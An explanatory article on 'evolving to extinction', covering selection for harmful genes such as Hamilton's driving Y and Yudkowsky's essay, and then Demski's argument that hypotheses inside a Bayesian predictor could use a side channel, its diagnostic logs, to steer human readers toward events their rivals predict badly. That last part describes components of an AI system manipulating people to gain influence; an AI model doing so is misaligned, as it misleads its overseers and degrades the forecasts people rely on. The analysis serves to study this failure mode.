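# Evolving to extinction in natural selection and in Bayesian prediction

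## Relative and absolute success under selection

Evolving to extinction is the process by which natural selection drives a species to die out, because the genes that spread fastest within it harm it as a whole. Biologists call this outcome evolutionary suicide. *Evolving to Extinction* is also the title of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog on the systemic mistakes that people make, and is dated 16 November 2007 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong. The essay argues against the belief that evolution works for the good of the species. According to Yudkowsky, a gene spreads by outcopying its alternatives, and it can keep spreading until the species is extinct.

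Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to prediction in "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction", a LessWrong post that GreaterWrong dates to 14 February 2020. The post considers a predictor that gives weight to many hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to revise those weights as evidence arrives. If the hypotheses can influence events, he argued, the predictor may shift weight to those that make events harder for their rivals to predict, making its own forecasts worse. Nothing dies in the model, and Demski calls the title hyperbole. But in both arguments, whether a type spreads depends on how it fares against its rivals, and how the whole population fares can drop out of the calculation.

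### Genes and their frequencies

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene, found at the same place on a chromosome. The shares of a gene's alleles in a population always add up to one, so an allele can become more common only at the expense of others. Yudkowsky calls this a zero-sum game for frequency. An allele reaches fixation when it has replaced all the alternatives.

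Evolution changes the frequencies of alleles in a population over generations, while each animal keeps the genes it was born with. Yudkowsky describes the signature of selection as a gene rising from 0.00001% of the gene pool to 99%. Such a gene rises because its carriers leave more copies of it than the carriers of its alternatives leave of theirs. This process doesn't depend on whether the species would do better with another allele, or on future conditions such as the next ice age. An allele that helps the species will spread if that help also causes it to be copied more than its alternatives, but otherwise it can lose to an allele that harms the species.

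### The sex ratio

Absolute fitness is the number of copies or offspring that a type leaves, whatever its rivals do. Relative fitness is how fast the type multiplies compared with those rivals. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the old puzzle of why most species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers. One male can father the children of many females, so a species would seem to need far fewer males.

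He imagines two groups on opposite sides of a mountain. Each mother in group A has two sons and two daughters, and each mother in group B has one son and three daughters. Only daughters bear the next generation, so if there are males enough to fertilize them all, the descendants of one founding mother in each group come to:

| | Group A | Group B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 | 4 | none |
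| Grandchildren | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 50% |
| Great-grandchildren | 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 | 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | 125% |

Group B pulls further ahead with every generation, but the habit of bearing mostly daughters cannot last within the group. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have as many children as the females. Group B has three females for each male, so if each female has four children, each male has twelve on average.

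A mother in group B who bears four sons can expect 4 × 12 = 48 grandchildren (the numbers are an illustration and do not come from Yudkowsky's essay). Her neighbors, who each have three daughters and a son, can expect 3 × 4 + 12 = 24. The 24 is double the figure in the table because here each grandchild is counted once for each grandmother. An allele that disposes mothers to bear sons therefore leaves about twice as many copies as its alternative. But the mother of four sons has added no females to the group, and the number of females limits how many children the group can have.

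The general form of this reasoning is known as Fisher's principle, after the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, who set it out in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Darwin had sketched something similar in 1871, and Carl Düsing published a mathematical version in the 1880s. If sons and daughters cost their parents the same, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that fewer males than females are born.
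2. The two sexes have the same total number of children, so the average male has more of them than the average female.
3. Parents with an inherited tendency to bear sons then have more grandchildren than other parents.
4. The alleles behind that tendency spread, and the proportion of males rises.
5. The advantage of sons shrinks as the sexes approach equal numbers, and at equality it is gone.
6. If females are the rarer sex, the same steps run the other way, so the population returns to equality from either side.

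In the illustration, once there are equal numbers of each sex, every child has four children of its own, so any family with four children yields sixteen grandchildren, whatever its mix of sons and daughters. If one sex takes more resources to raise, selection equalizes the total resources parents devote to each sex, not the number of each born. Yudkowsky notes that if a son takes half the resources of a daughter, twice as many sons will be born.

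So a population that began like group B ends like group A. Its number of females used to triple each generation and now only doubles, although every allele that spread did so because it had the higher relative fitness. Group selection, meaning selection through differences in the survival or growth of whole groups, opposes this change, since groups like B outgrow groups like A. Yudkowsky takes the near-equal numbers of boys and girls in any maternity ward as a sign that group selection on the sex ratio is very weak in humans. That inference depends on boys and girls having required about the same parental investment from hunter-gatherers, which he thinks likely but does not establish. Fisher's argument also depends on males competing for mates across the whole population, and where mating is local the sex ratio need not be equal.

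### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Biologists write the effect of selection on shares as the replicator equation. Let x_i be the share of type i in the population, and w_i its fitness, the average number of descendants that each member of the type leaves. One generation later the share is

x_i' = x_i w_i / w_mean

where w_mean is the mean fitness, the sum of x_k w_k over all types k. It is also the factor by which the whole population grows or shrinks. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H_i after some evidence E:

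P(H_i | E) = P(H_i) P(E | H_i) / P(E)

where P(E) is the sum of P(H_k) P(E | H_k) over all hypotheses k. The two formulas are the same formula with different labels:

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of a type, x_i | Prior: the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(H_i) |
| Fitness, w_i | Likelihood: the probability that the hypothesis gave to what then happened, P(E \| H_i) |
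| Mean fitness, w_mean | Probability of the evidence, P(E) |
| New share, x_i' | Posterior: the probability after the evidence, P(H_i \| E) |

Write the replicator equation for two types and divide one line by the other. The mean fitness cancels:

x_i' / x_j' = (x_i / x_j) × (w_i / w_j)

The odds between two types change only by the ratio of their fitnesses, so an event that multiplies every fitness by the same factor does not affect the odds. The odds between two hypotheses likewise change only by the ratio of their likelihoods.

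The shares of different types in a population do not show whether the population is growing or shrinking. If a fifth of a population is type 1, with fitness 3, and the rest is type 2, with fitness 1.5, mean fitness is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8. The population grows by 80% in a generation, and type 1 rises from a fifth to a third. If both fitnesses are divided by five, to 0.6 and 0.3, type 1 still rises from a fifth to a third, then to a half, two thirds and four fifths. Over those four generations, a population of 10,000 falls to 3,600, then 1,440, 648 and 324.

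The same numbers work for a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages the forecasts of many hypotheses, each weighted by how well it has predicted so far. Suppose hypothesis 1 has a weight of 0.2 and gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, while hypothesis 2 has a weight of 0.8 and gives it 0.3. The mixture's forecast is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. If it rains, this is P(E), the probability the mixture gave to what happened, which corresponds to mean fitness, and hypothesis 1's weight rises to a third. A common score for forecasts is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which here is about 1.02 (in natural logarithms). If both hypotheses had given rain only a tenth of the probability, 0.06 and 0.03, the mixture's loss would have been about 3.32, but the weights would have shifted in the same way, because Bayes' rule moves weight toward the better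 of the available forecasters however bad they all were.

In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) make this separation explicit for populations. They write a type's fitness as the probability that the type, read as a forecast, gives to the state of the environment, times a multiplier that depends only on the environment. The multiplier affects whether the population grows but cancels out of relative fitness. Over a long run, the average logarithm of a type's fitness is the average logarithm of the multiplier, minus the entropy of the environment (its unpredictability), minus the mismatch between the type's forecasts and the true frequencies of events. Only the mismatch differs between types, so a less predictable environment slows the growth of every type equally.

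### How far the match extends

The statistician Cosma Shalizi and Harper independently pointed out the match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation in 2009. Shalizi noticed it while studying how updating behaves when every available hypothesis is false. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi 2009) describes updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. The likelihood of a hypothesis changes from one observation to the next, but it does not depend on how much weight the hypothesis or its rivals hold. Shalizi therefore calls updating "an extra simple case" of the replicator equation. In biology, a type's fitness often does depend on how common the types are, which is called frequency-dependent selection. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper 2010), the revised text of the other 2009 paper,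 has much the same table of matching terms. It also concludes that Bayesian inference is formally a special case, because fitness in the replicator equation may depend on the entire population.

The match between selection and Bayes' rule breaks down when there is mutation. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, splits each generation into two steps. In the selection step, the shares change exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the mutation step, some offspring turn into other types, which moves share between types regardless of fitness, and Bayes' rule on a fixed list of hypotheses has no such step. The closest statistical model is a hidden Markov model, in which the quantity being estimated changes between observations, as Akyıldız showed in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017). The match also ignores chance, which matters in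 small populations, and it is exact only for organisms that copy themselves whole, without sex. It fits a sex-ratio gene only loosely, but it fits a Y chromosome much better because the Y passes almost intact from father to son.

Recent authors disagree about what the match means. Bettencourt and colleagues want to define fitness as a likelihood, and *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) treats a whole reproducing population as carrying out Bayesian inference. Iacovacci objects that Bayesian updating shares the form of the replicator equation with many growth processes that nobody would call inference.

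The sharpest difference concerns frequency dependence, where fitness depends on the shares. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats the replicator equation as a Bayesian update even in this case. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) warns that a common rule for normalizing shares does not make such a system a Bayesian filter or show that it maximizes anything. The warning seems right to the extent that a likelihood that changes with the weights is no longer just a forecast of outside events. But the cancellation of common factors depends only on the algebra, which neither paper disputes.

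Whether selection can do damage also depends on whether fitness is frequency-dependent. If fitnesses are constant and there is no mutation, mean fitness cannot fall. Iacovacci gives its change in one generation as the variance of fitness divided by the mean, and a variance is never negative. In the illustration, the dying population's mean fitness rises from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 even as its numbers collapse. Selection slowed that decline, which had another cause.

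Selection itself can make a population decline only if the spread of a type changes the fitnesses. If the spread lowers all of them by the same factor, that factor cancels from the odds and the type keeps spreading. In group B, the spread of sons slows the population's growth. A driving Y, a Y chromosome whose carriers father only or mostly sons, can leave a population with no females. The equivalent for a Bayesian mixture would be likelihoods that depend on the weights. Shalizi proves that, under certain conditions, weight concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the process that generates the data, but his proofs assume that this process is fixed. That assumption would fail if hypotheses influenced the events they forecast.

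## Genes that spread while their species dies out

A gene can help to end its species in two ways, and Yudkowsky gives examples of both under the name "evolving to extinction". The trait that spreads may destroy the population. Cancer cells outcompete the body's other cells until the body dies, and a virus may replicate so fast that it kills its hosts before they can pass it on. Alternatively, selection may remove a trait that the species will need in a later crisis. His example is a "Frodo gene", which makes its carrier sacrifice itself to save the whole species. The rescue benefits carriers and non-carriers equally, so it doesn't change the ratio between them, but the sacrifice leaves fewer carriers. If such threats keep coming, the gene disappears and the species dies out soon afterwards.

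Readers of the essay disputed the name. One, discussing mice that father only sons, asked how a population that simply runs out of females is evolving. Another answered that evolution means a change in gene frequencies, and that the mutant gene does take over among the survivors while any remain. A third view was that the name might exclude cases where the environment changes for outside reasons, such as an ice age, but should cover cases where evolution itself causes the change. Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" in a similar way. The 2005 review *Evolutionary suicide* applies it to viable populations whose own adaptation leaves them unable to survive, whereas a species without Frodo genes is still viable until the next disaster.

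### Perfect DNA copying

The most detailed of Yudkowsky's crisis examples is a gene complex that copies DNA without error. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most mutations are harmful.
2. Animals that copy their DNA perfectly therefore have healthier descendants.
3. In a sexual species they lose nothing by not mutating, because a beneficial mutation that arises in another family can reach their descendants through mating.
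4. Perfect copying spreads to fixation, and new mutations stop.
5. Ten thousand years later an ice age comes, and the species cannot adapt and dies out.

The species has to be sexual because of step 3. In an asexual lineage, a gene that raises the mutation rate stays attached to any beneficial mutation it causes, so it can spread with it. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* offers this explanation for high-mutation strains that evolved in laboratory cultures of bacteria.

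Step 4 is the weak one. As one commenter pointed out, accurate copying takes energy and resources, so selection stops favoring greater accuracy once using them reduces fitness more than the prevented mutations would. Even if accuracy took no energy or resources, improving it would help less as errors became rare. The geneticist Michael Lynch has argued that mutation rates stop falling when the advantage of a slightly better copier is too small to overcome chance, which happens sooner in small populations. Sex reduces that advantage further, because it soon separates the gene for accurate copying from the undamaged genes that it preserved. But Lynch's limit applies to gradual improvement, and Yudkowsky imagines a perfect mechanism that arrives all at once, so the commenter's objection is the better one to his version.

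Step 5 would also take longer than it might seem, because a species without new mutations can keep recombining its existing alleles until selection and chance have eliminated most of the variety. The argument shows that selection would not preserve mutation merely because the species will need it later. It does not describe an actual extinction, since every known species still mutates.

### Hamilton's driving Y chromosome

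The clearest case of a trait that destroys its own population is a driving Y chromosome, which the English biologist W. D. Hamilton analyzed in 1967. In mammals and many insects, males have an X and a Y chromosome, and normally about half their sperm carry each. Offspring that receive the Y are male. Hamilton supposed that sperm carrying a mutant Y always fertilize the egg, so a male with that Y has only sons. Daughters do not inherit their father's Y and cannot pass it on, so the mutant Y gains whenever a son replaces a daughter.

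He started with one carrier among 1,000 males, and assumed that mating is random and that each female has two offspring. A female who mates with a normal male has one son and one daughter on average. A female who mates with a carrier has two sons, who are both carriers. Let F be the number of females and r the number of carriers for each normal male. One generation later these are

r' = 2r

F' = F / (1 + r)

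The second line holds because only females who mate with normal males have daughters, and they are a fraction 1/(1 + r) of the total. If the population starts with 1,000 animals of each sex, the equations give:

| Generation | Carriers among males | Females | All animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3% | 970 | 1,970 |
| 8 | 20% | 783 | 1,766 |
| 10 | 51% | 412 | 1,246 |
| 12 | 80% | 67 | 407 |
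| 14 | 94% | 1.4 | 26 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.1 | 3 |

The expected number of females is below one by generation 15, but the mutant's advantage stays the same throughout. With F females and M males, each male can expect F/M mates. A carrier leaves two sons per mate and a normal male leaves one, so their fitnesses, counted in sons, are 2F/M and F/M. In generation 12 there are 67 females and about 340 males, so the average carrier leaves only 0.4 sons, but that is still twice the 0.2 left by a normal male. The shortage of females reduces both fitnesses without changing their ratio, so the driving Y keeps spreading as the population collapses.

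Hamilton also considered a driving X, whose carriers father only daughters. It spreads about a third as fast. The population grows at an accelerating rate as long as the remaining males can fertilize all the females, then collapses when males run short.

### Lyttle's fly cages

In 1977 the geneticist T. W. Lyttle reported testing this kind of drive in fruit flies. In place of a driving Y, he used a Y chromosome joined to a copy of chromosome 2 that carried Segregation Distorter, a gene complex that disables sperm with the normal chromosome 2. Males with the joined chromosomes fathered only sons. In cages with normal flies they became steadily more common, and the populations generally died out within about seven generations for lack of females. Lyttle estimated that these males were two to four times as fit as their rivals, whatever their starting frequency. In Hamilton's model the factor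 is two, so the higher estimates help explain why the populations died out so quickly.

The same construct did worse against wild-type populations in which some flies already carried suppressors, genes that block the distorter. Hamilton had expected suppressors to spread, because when females are scarce, Fisher's principle favors any gene outside the Y that restores daughters. *A Genetic Basis for a Postmeiotic X Versus Y Chromosome Intragenomic Conflict* predicts the same for sex-ratio distorters in general. One of Yudkowsky's commenters similarly objected that other mice would evolve a tendency to bear daughters. The reply was that the species might die out before the right mutation appeared.

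Lyttle's later work suggests that the outcome depends on how much time the population has to respond. Lyttle (1979), in *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems .2*, tracked how genes that modify the distorter accumulated in caged populations. Suppressors were the normal response, but Lyttle (1981), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3*, traced one population's survival to flies with an extra sex chromosome. A fruit fly with two X chromosomes and a Y is female. About 4% of her eggs carry both Xs, and these develop into daughters even when fertilized by a sperm with the driving Y. In Lyttle's simulations, this stabilized the population at about 60% males. The simulations also indicated that strong distortion would kill a population before suppressors could accumulate but would favor the abnormal chromosomes, while weak distortion had the opposite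 effect.

### The gene in Yudkowsky's mice

The well-known segregation distorter in mice is the t haplotype, a variant of a long stretch of chromosome 17. *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver* (Kelemen and Vicoso, 2017) reports that more than 90% of a carrier male's offspring inherit it, compared with half of a carrier female's. It damages the sperm that lack it. But mice with two copies have much lower viability and fertility, which keeps it from fixation. Yudkowsky writes that some mice have a segregation distorter on the male sex chromosome, and that carriers father only sons. The t haplotype does not fit that description, because it is not on a sex chromosome and does not produce all-male broods.

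*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* describes the standard prediction of how common the t haplotype should be. The prediction assumes that carrier males transmit it 90% of the time, that mating is random in a very large population, and that every embryo with two copies dies. Two-thirds of mice should then carry one copy. A third of eggs and 60% of sperm would have the t haplotype, so a fifth of embryos would have two copies and die, and two-thirds of the survivors would again be carriers. The t haplotype would then make up 33% of all copies of this stretch of chromosome 17, but surveys of wild mice usually find between 5% and 15%. Kelemen and Vicoso give a range of 10–25%, which is also below the prediction.

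Biologists call this the t frequency paradox and disagree about its cause. Richard Lewontin proposed in the early 1960s that small groups of mice die out when all their males have two copies and are sterile. Mating behavior may matter too. If females mate with several males in quick succession, the damaged ejaculates of carriers compete with normal ones. Females might also avoid carriers. According to *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, a carrier female who mates with a carrier male has about four pups instead of seven.

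Yudkowsky mentions speculation that group selection keeps his mouse gene rare. That fits the t haplotype, whereas the all-male broods fit Hamilton's driving Y, so he probably merged the two. The sex chromosomes of house mice do conflict. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes an arms race between *Sly*, a gene on the Y, and its relatives *Slx* and *Slxl1* on the X, with roughly 50 to 150 copies in different populations. *Mild reproductive impact of a Y chromosome deletion on a C57BL/6J substrain* reports that males missing part of the Y father too many daughters, which suggests that an intact Y counteracts a bias toward the X, an effect far short of producing only sons.

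Another mouse species, the African pygmy mouse, has a distorted sex-determination system that produces extra females. In some populations, up to 60% of females have a Y chromosome, which *Unusual Mammalian Sex Determination Systems* attributes to a variant X chromosome that makes XY animals female. The closest real example of Y-linked drive that Hamilton had was the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, in which some hybrid males fathered only sons.

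### Local collapse and group selection

Yudkowsky's error about the chromosome does not affect his next point. He writes that if mice could fly and migrated for the winter, they would probably form a single breeding population, and the distorter would spread through all of it and end the species. Hamilton had described how, when animals stay put and mate mostly with their neighbors, a driving Y makes the local population collapse and normal immigrants from the surrounding area tend to fill the empty space. The driver may then persist, with its local spread balanced by recolonization.

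This is group selection in the sense that groups with the driver die out and others replace them. Losing whole groups can change a population's traits, as DeLong, Coblentz and colleagues (2026) showed in the laboratory in *Evidence for the Stability Selection Mechanism in a Live Predator–Prey System*. They kept a single-celled predator, *Didinium*, with its prey, *Paramecium*. The stability of each pairing depended on the prey's genes, and losing the unstable pairings shifted the population's traits.

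Still, a driver can be rare for reasons other than group selection. In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a driving X father almost entirely daughters. Policansky (1974), in *Sex-ratio, meiotic drive, and group selection in Drosophila pseudoobscura*, found that these males produce about half as many sperm as normal males and fertilize about half as many eggs, which roughly cancels the benefit of putting the X into every sperm.

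### Evolutionary suicide without distorters

Selection can also destroy a population whose genes are all inherited fairly. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, modeled consumers that live on another population, such as predators on prey. A consumer type with harvesting intensity s grows at the rate

e s N − m − c C

where N is the density of the prey, C is the density of consumers, e is the efficiency with which consumers turn food into offspring, and m and c set their death rates. A higher s always gives a higher growth rate in the same conditions, however scarce the prey are, so selection always favors harvesting more. A type that held back would leave more prey for its rivals as well as for itself. In the model, the prey also need one another's company to reproduce, and below a certain density they cannot recover. When harvesting intensity passes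 a threshold, the prey collapse and the consumers starve.

This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. In the harvesting model the advantage of greedier types depends on how much prey is left, so selection is frequency-dependent. But Parvinen and Dieckmann show in a second model that evolutionary suicide is possible without frequency dependence. There the evolving trait is a growth rate, s, and a population of one type changes according to

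N' = s N² e^(−N)

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and N is measured in arbitrary units. Growth is poor at low densities, because mates are hard to find, and at high densities, because of crowding. The ratio between the fitnesses of two types is always the ratio of their s values, whatever the population is doing. Selection therefore keeps raising s. The population begins to swing between high and low densities, then fluctuates chaotically, and once s passes about 19.63 it goes extinct.

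For example, with s = 20, a population at density 2 jumps to 10.8 and then crashes to 0.047. That is below the density of about 0.053 it needs to replace itself, so it falls to 0.041, then 0.033, and keeps shrinking. Hamilton's driving Y seems to meet the same definition of frequency-independent selection, since its advantage over a normal Y is always two to one. The earlier result that mean fitness cannot fall requires each fitness to be constant, not just the ratio between them.

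### Evidence from experiments and from nature

The best-known experiments outside fly genetics use *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather into fruiting bodies, where some become hardy spores. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported in 2003 that cheaters, strains that benefit from this cooperation without contributing their share, could drive whole populations extinct once they were common. In a 2005 paper, *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, they mixed nine natural strains in all 36 possible pairs. In most pairs at least one strain strongly harmed the other, and in a majority the harm was mutual and reduced the total number of spores, sometimes to extinction. The later experiment is weaker evidence for evolutionary suicide because its strains came from distant places, so their antagonism had not evolved within the population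 it destroyed.

The evidence for wild species is much weaker. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether anyone has observed a disease evolving to extinction. *Virulence and Vertically Transmitted Pathogens*, a modeling paper from 2025, describes conditions in which a pathogen almost disappears as it and its host evolve together. But this is a model, and the host's evolution partly causes the decline.

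Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that evolutionary suicide may be common, since most species known from fossils are extinct, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to tell why those species died out. Evolution's effect on survival is hard to measure even in living populations, as *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* notes for evolutionary rescue, in which adaptation saves a declining population. Because extinction is partly a matter of chance, researchers must follow many replicate populations for many generations, in environments they do not control. Showing that adaptation had driven a population extinct would involve the same difficulties.

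*Relating Rates of Global Change, Evolutionary Adaptation, and Extinction* (Rothman and Petrovskii) assumes that species die out when they adapt too slowly, and its model's curve matches the relation between extinction rates and past changes in the carbon cycle. This suggests that many extinctions can be explained without harmful adaptation. Ostracods, which are small shelled crustaceans, may be an exception. AFP (2018) reported research linking heavy investment in male reproduction to extinction in fossil ostracods, perhaps because it left less energy for coping with change.

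Experiments with animals complicate that explanation, because competition for mates can also protect a population. *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity* (Pointer, Nash and colleagues, 2026) found that beetle populations under stronger sexual selection carried fewer harmful mutations, and that the number of these mutations predicted extinction risk. *Fighting Through the Heat* reports that in small mite populations, the long-term benefits of sexual selection can at least make up for the deaths it causes.

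The suppressors in wild flies are firmer but indirect evidence. They suggest that drivers have spread in nature often enough for selection to favor defenses against them. But suppressors can be found only in populations that survived, not in any that a driver wiped out.

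## Demski's argument about competing hypotheses in a Bayesian predictor

Hamilton's driving Y keeps its advantage over the normal Y even as the population collapses. Demski looks for a similar effect in a Bayesian mixture, starting with an imaginary "toxic gas gene" that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. Everyone's fitness falls, but the carriers' fitness falls less, so the gene spreads, possibly until the species is extinct. Demski thinks we are lucky that it has usually been hard to harm everyone while harming oneself slightly less.

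The predictor in Demski's example contains a large, fixed set of hypotheses, each a piece of computer code that outputs a forecast. Every hypothesis can also write to the system's diagnostic logs, which are meant for people to read. Demski calls this a side channel, meaning any way for a hypothesis to affect the world other than through its official forecast. For example, a hypothesis might print stock tips in the logs, and readers might act on them.

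A hypothesis gains no weight by writing messages that help its rivals predict the world as much as they help it. If its readers settle into a routine, for example, its rivals can forecast them better too. Suppose every hypothesis used to give a probability of 0.9 to what happened and now gives 0.99. All the likelihoods have risen by the same factor, which cancels from the odds, so the weights stay the same. A message helps its author only if people respond by doing something to which the author gave more probability than its rivals did. Demski concludes that weight would flow to hypotheses that cause events to which the others give low probability. These hypotheses would come to dominate the system and would make events as unpredictable for it as they could, as long as some hypothesis within it could still predict them.

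The argument needs six premises, the last of which Demski leaves implicit:

1. The set of hypotheses is fixed, and Bayes' rule alone sets their weights.
2. A hypothesis can do something besides forecasting, such as writing to the logs.
3. People act on what they read there, and pay more attention to hypotheses with more weight.
4. Their actions change the events that the system has to forecast.
5. The author of a message forecasts the resulting events better than its rivals do.
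6. The set contains such a hypothesis from the start, since Bayes' rule cannot create one.

None of these requires the hypothesis to have a plan. A program that wrote messages at random and happened to predict their effects well would gain weight in the same way.

### A manipulator takes over

Demski gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that before any interference, every hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to what happens in each round. The mixture then does too, so its log loss is 0.152 bits per round, using base-2 logarithms. One hypothesis, the manipulator, has a weight of 1/1000. It starts producing messages, and people act on all of them regardless of its weight. From then on, the manipulator assigns probability 0.6 to what happens, and its rivals assign 0.3.

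The manipulator's odds against all the rival hypotheses combined start at 1 to 999 and double every round. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even.

| Rounds completed | Manipulator's weight | Mixture's loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.74 bits |
| 5 | 3% | 1.69 bits |
| 8 | 20% | 1.47 bits |
| 10 | 51% | 1.15 bits |
| 12 | 80% | 0.89 bits |
| 15 | 97% | 0.76 bits |
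| 20 | 99.9% | 0.74 bits |

The mixture's loss settles near 0.737 bits, which equals the manipulator's loss and is almost five times what the mixture lost before the interference. The Bayesian updates are still correct, because the manipulator did make better predictions of the events that took place.

The weights in the table match the shares of carriers in Hamilton's population because both start at one in a thousand and double. But as Demski admits, nothing in the model goes extinct, and the mixture keeps forecasting no matter how high its loss is.

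### The guarantee on total loss

A standard guarantee about Bayesian mixtures seems to rule out this kind of failure. It limits how far a mixture's total log loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in it. Let p_i be the prior weight of hypothesis i, and Q_i the probability it gave to the whole sequence of events, which is the product of its forecasts for the events that happened. Let Q be the same product for the mixture. In each round Bayes' rule divides every weight by the mixture's forecast, and these divisors cancel when the rounds are multiplied together, leaving

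Q = p_1 Q_1 + p_2 Q_2 + ...

No term in this sum is negative, so Q is at least as large as any one of them, p_i Q_i. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, and writing L for total loss, gives

L ≤ L_i + log(1/p_i)

For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1000, the last term is about 10 bits, however many rounds there are.

The illustration is consistent with this guarantee. Over the first twenty rounds of interference, the manipulator loses 14.7 bits, each rival loses 34.7, and the mixture loses 24.7, which is 10 more than the manipulator. Without the interference, different events would have occurred, and the mixture would have lost only about 3 bits. The guarantee does not cover that comparison because it only compares losses on the same events. It holds for every possible sequence of events, including those that a hypothesis has caused, but it does not limit how hard the events are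 to predict.

### When the damage lasts

The loss stays high in the illustration only because the manipulator is uncertain about the events it causes. Suppose it assigns them probability 0.9, while its rivals still assign 0.3. Its odds then triple every round and exceed 1:1 after seven rounds. The mixture's loss per round jumps to about 1.7 bits at first, then falls back to 0.152 bits. Since the manipulator loses no more per round than every hypothesis did before, the guarantee limits the extra loss over the whole episode to about 10 bits.

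Selection also favors manipulative hypotheses that predict more accurately. If one hypothesis gives the disturbed events a probability of 0.9 and another gives them 0.6, the odds shift toward the first by a factor of 1.5 every round. The mixture stays inaccurate only if even its best hypothesis predicts the disturbed world less well than the hypotheses predicted the undisturbed one. That could easily happen, because a message may lead people to do strange things that the hypothesis behind it can't predict exactly.

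Demski's claim that the winning hypotheses would make events as unpredictable as possible for the system has a limit. Once one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the system's forecasts are nearly the same as that hypothesis's forecasts, so the system predicts events almost as well as the hypothesis does.

A succession of manipulators could also keep the loss high. Suppose A and B each assign probability 0.9 to events they cause and 0.3 to events the other causes. After A has caused events for ten rounds, B's odds relative to A have fallen by a factor of 59,049. If B then takes over, it needs ten rounds to catch up, and the mixture loses about 1.7 bits in most of them. The guarantee still holds, because neither hypothesis predicts the whole sequence well. But if people pay more attention to hypotheses with more weight, they will hardly read B's messages by the time it tries to take over.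 B has a better chance if it can predict A's events as well as A can, because it then keeps its weight until it starts to interfere.

### Silent copies

Until then, B would gain as much from A's messages as A does. So would a copy of the manipulator that writes nothing, because it makes the same forecasts and its weight grows by the same factor in every round. If the manipulator and the copy have equal priors, each ends up with about half the weight. The toxic gas gene faces the same competition, since an allele that resisted the gas without producing any would spread just as fast, or faster if producing gas reduced fitness.

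So Bayes' rule favors hypotheses that predict a disturbance, whether or not they cause it. Demski described a similar effect in neural networks in an earlier post, *Partial Agency*. If one part of a network manipulates the data, other parts may benefit without helping to manipulate it. He compares them to parasites, and suggests that the manipulating part may lose more than it gains.

A silent copy in a Bayesian mixture takes a share of the weight without reducing the manipulator's likelihood. If attention depends on weight, the manipulator also loses readers. Enough silent copies could leave its messages with too few readers to sustain the disturbance.

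### Attention in proportion to weight

The premise that people pay more attention to weightier hypotheses also makes it harder for a manipulator to get started. Suppose the chance that people act on its message in a given round equals its weight. If they act, it gives 0.6 to what happens and its rivals give 0.3, as before. If they ignore it, the round is an ordinary one in which its rivals give 0.9 and it gives only 0.8, perhaps because the code that writes messages leaves it a slightly worse forecaster. (Assume that every hypothesis forecasts after seeing whether people have acted, so that the two cases pose different questions.)

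When people act on the message, the manipulator's odds double, which adds one bit to their logarithm. When they ignore it, the odds fall by a ninth, which subtracts 0.17 bits. If its weight is w, the average change per round is

w − 0.17 (1 − w)

This is positive only when w is above about 14.5%. A manipulator with a weight of 1/1000 therefore shrinks in almost every round. It might still pass the threshold through an extraordinary run of luck or by starting with a large prior. It could also forecast as well as its rivals until it had enough weight, and only then begin to write. That would require foresight or a program that happened to change its behavior at the right point.

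If the manipulator lost nothing when ignored, there would be no threshold, but it would rise slowly. Starting from 1/1000, it would need ten successful messages to pass even odds, which would take about 2,000 rounds on average, half of them spent waiting for the first success. Hamilton's driving Y avoids this delay because it doubles from the first carrier onward.

In another respect, though, the mixture is more like Hamilton's population when people's attention to messages depends on the manipulator's weight. The disturbance then grows as the manipulator spreads, so above the threshold a hypothesis can gain weight by making the mixture less accurate. With the 0.8 forecaster, the mixture's average loss is about 0.15 bits a round when the manipulator's weight is 1/1000, 0.37 at the threshold and 0.69 when it has half the weight. If people instead act on every message, the disturbance is complete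 from the first round, and the manipulator's rise makes the mixture more accurate.

### Assassination markets

Demski compares this problem to an assassination market, in which people can profit from a death by betting on it and then causing it. He argues that any prediction market on the lifespans of public figures is equivalent to an assassination market, because their deaths are hard to predict but easier to cause. He had discussed the problem in *Futarchy Fix*, a post about futarchy. Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions.

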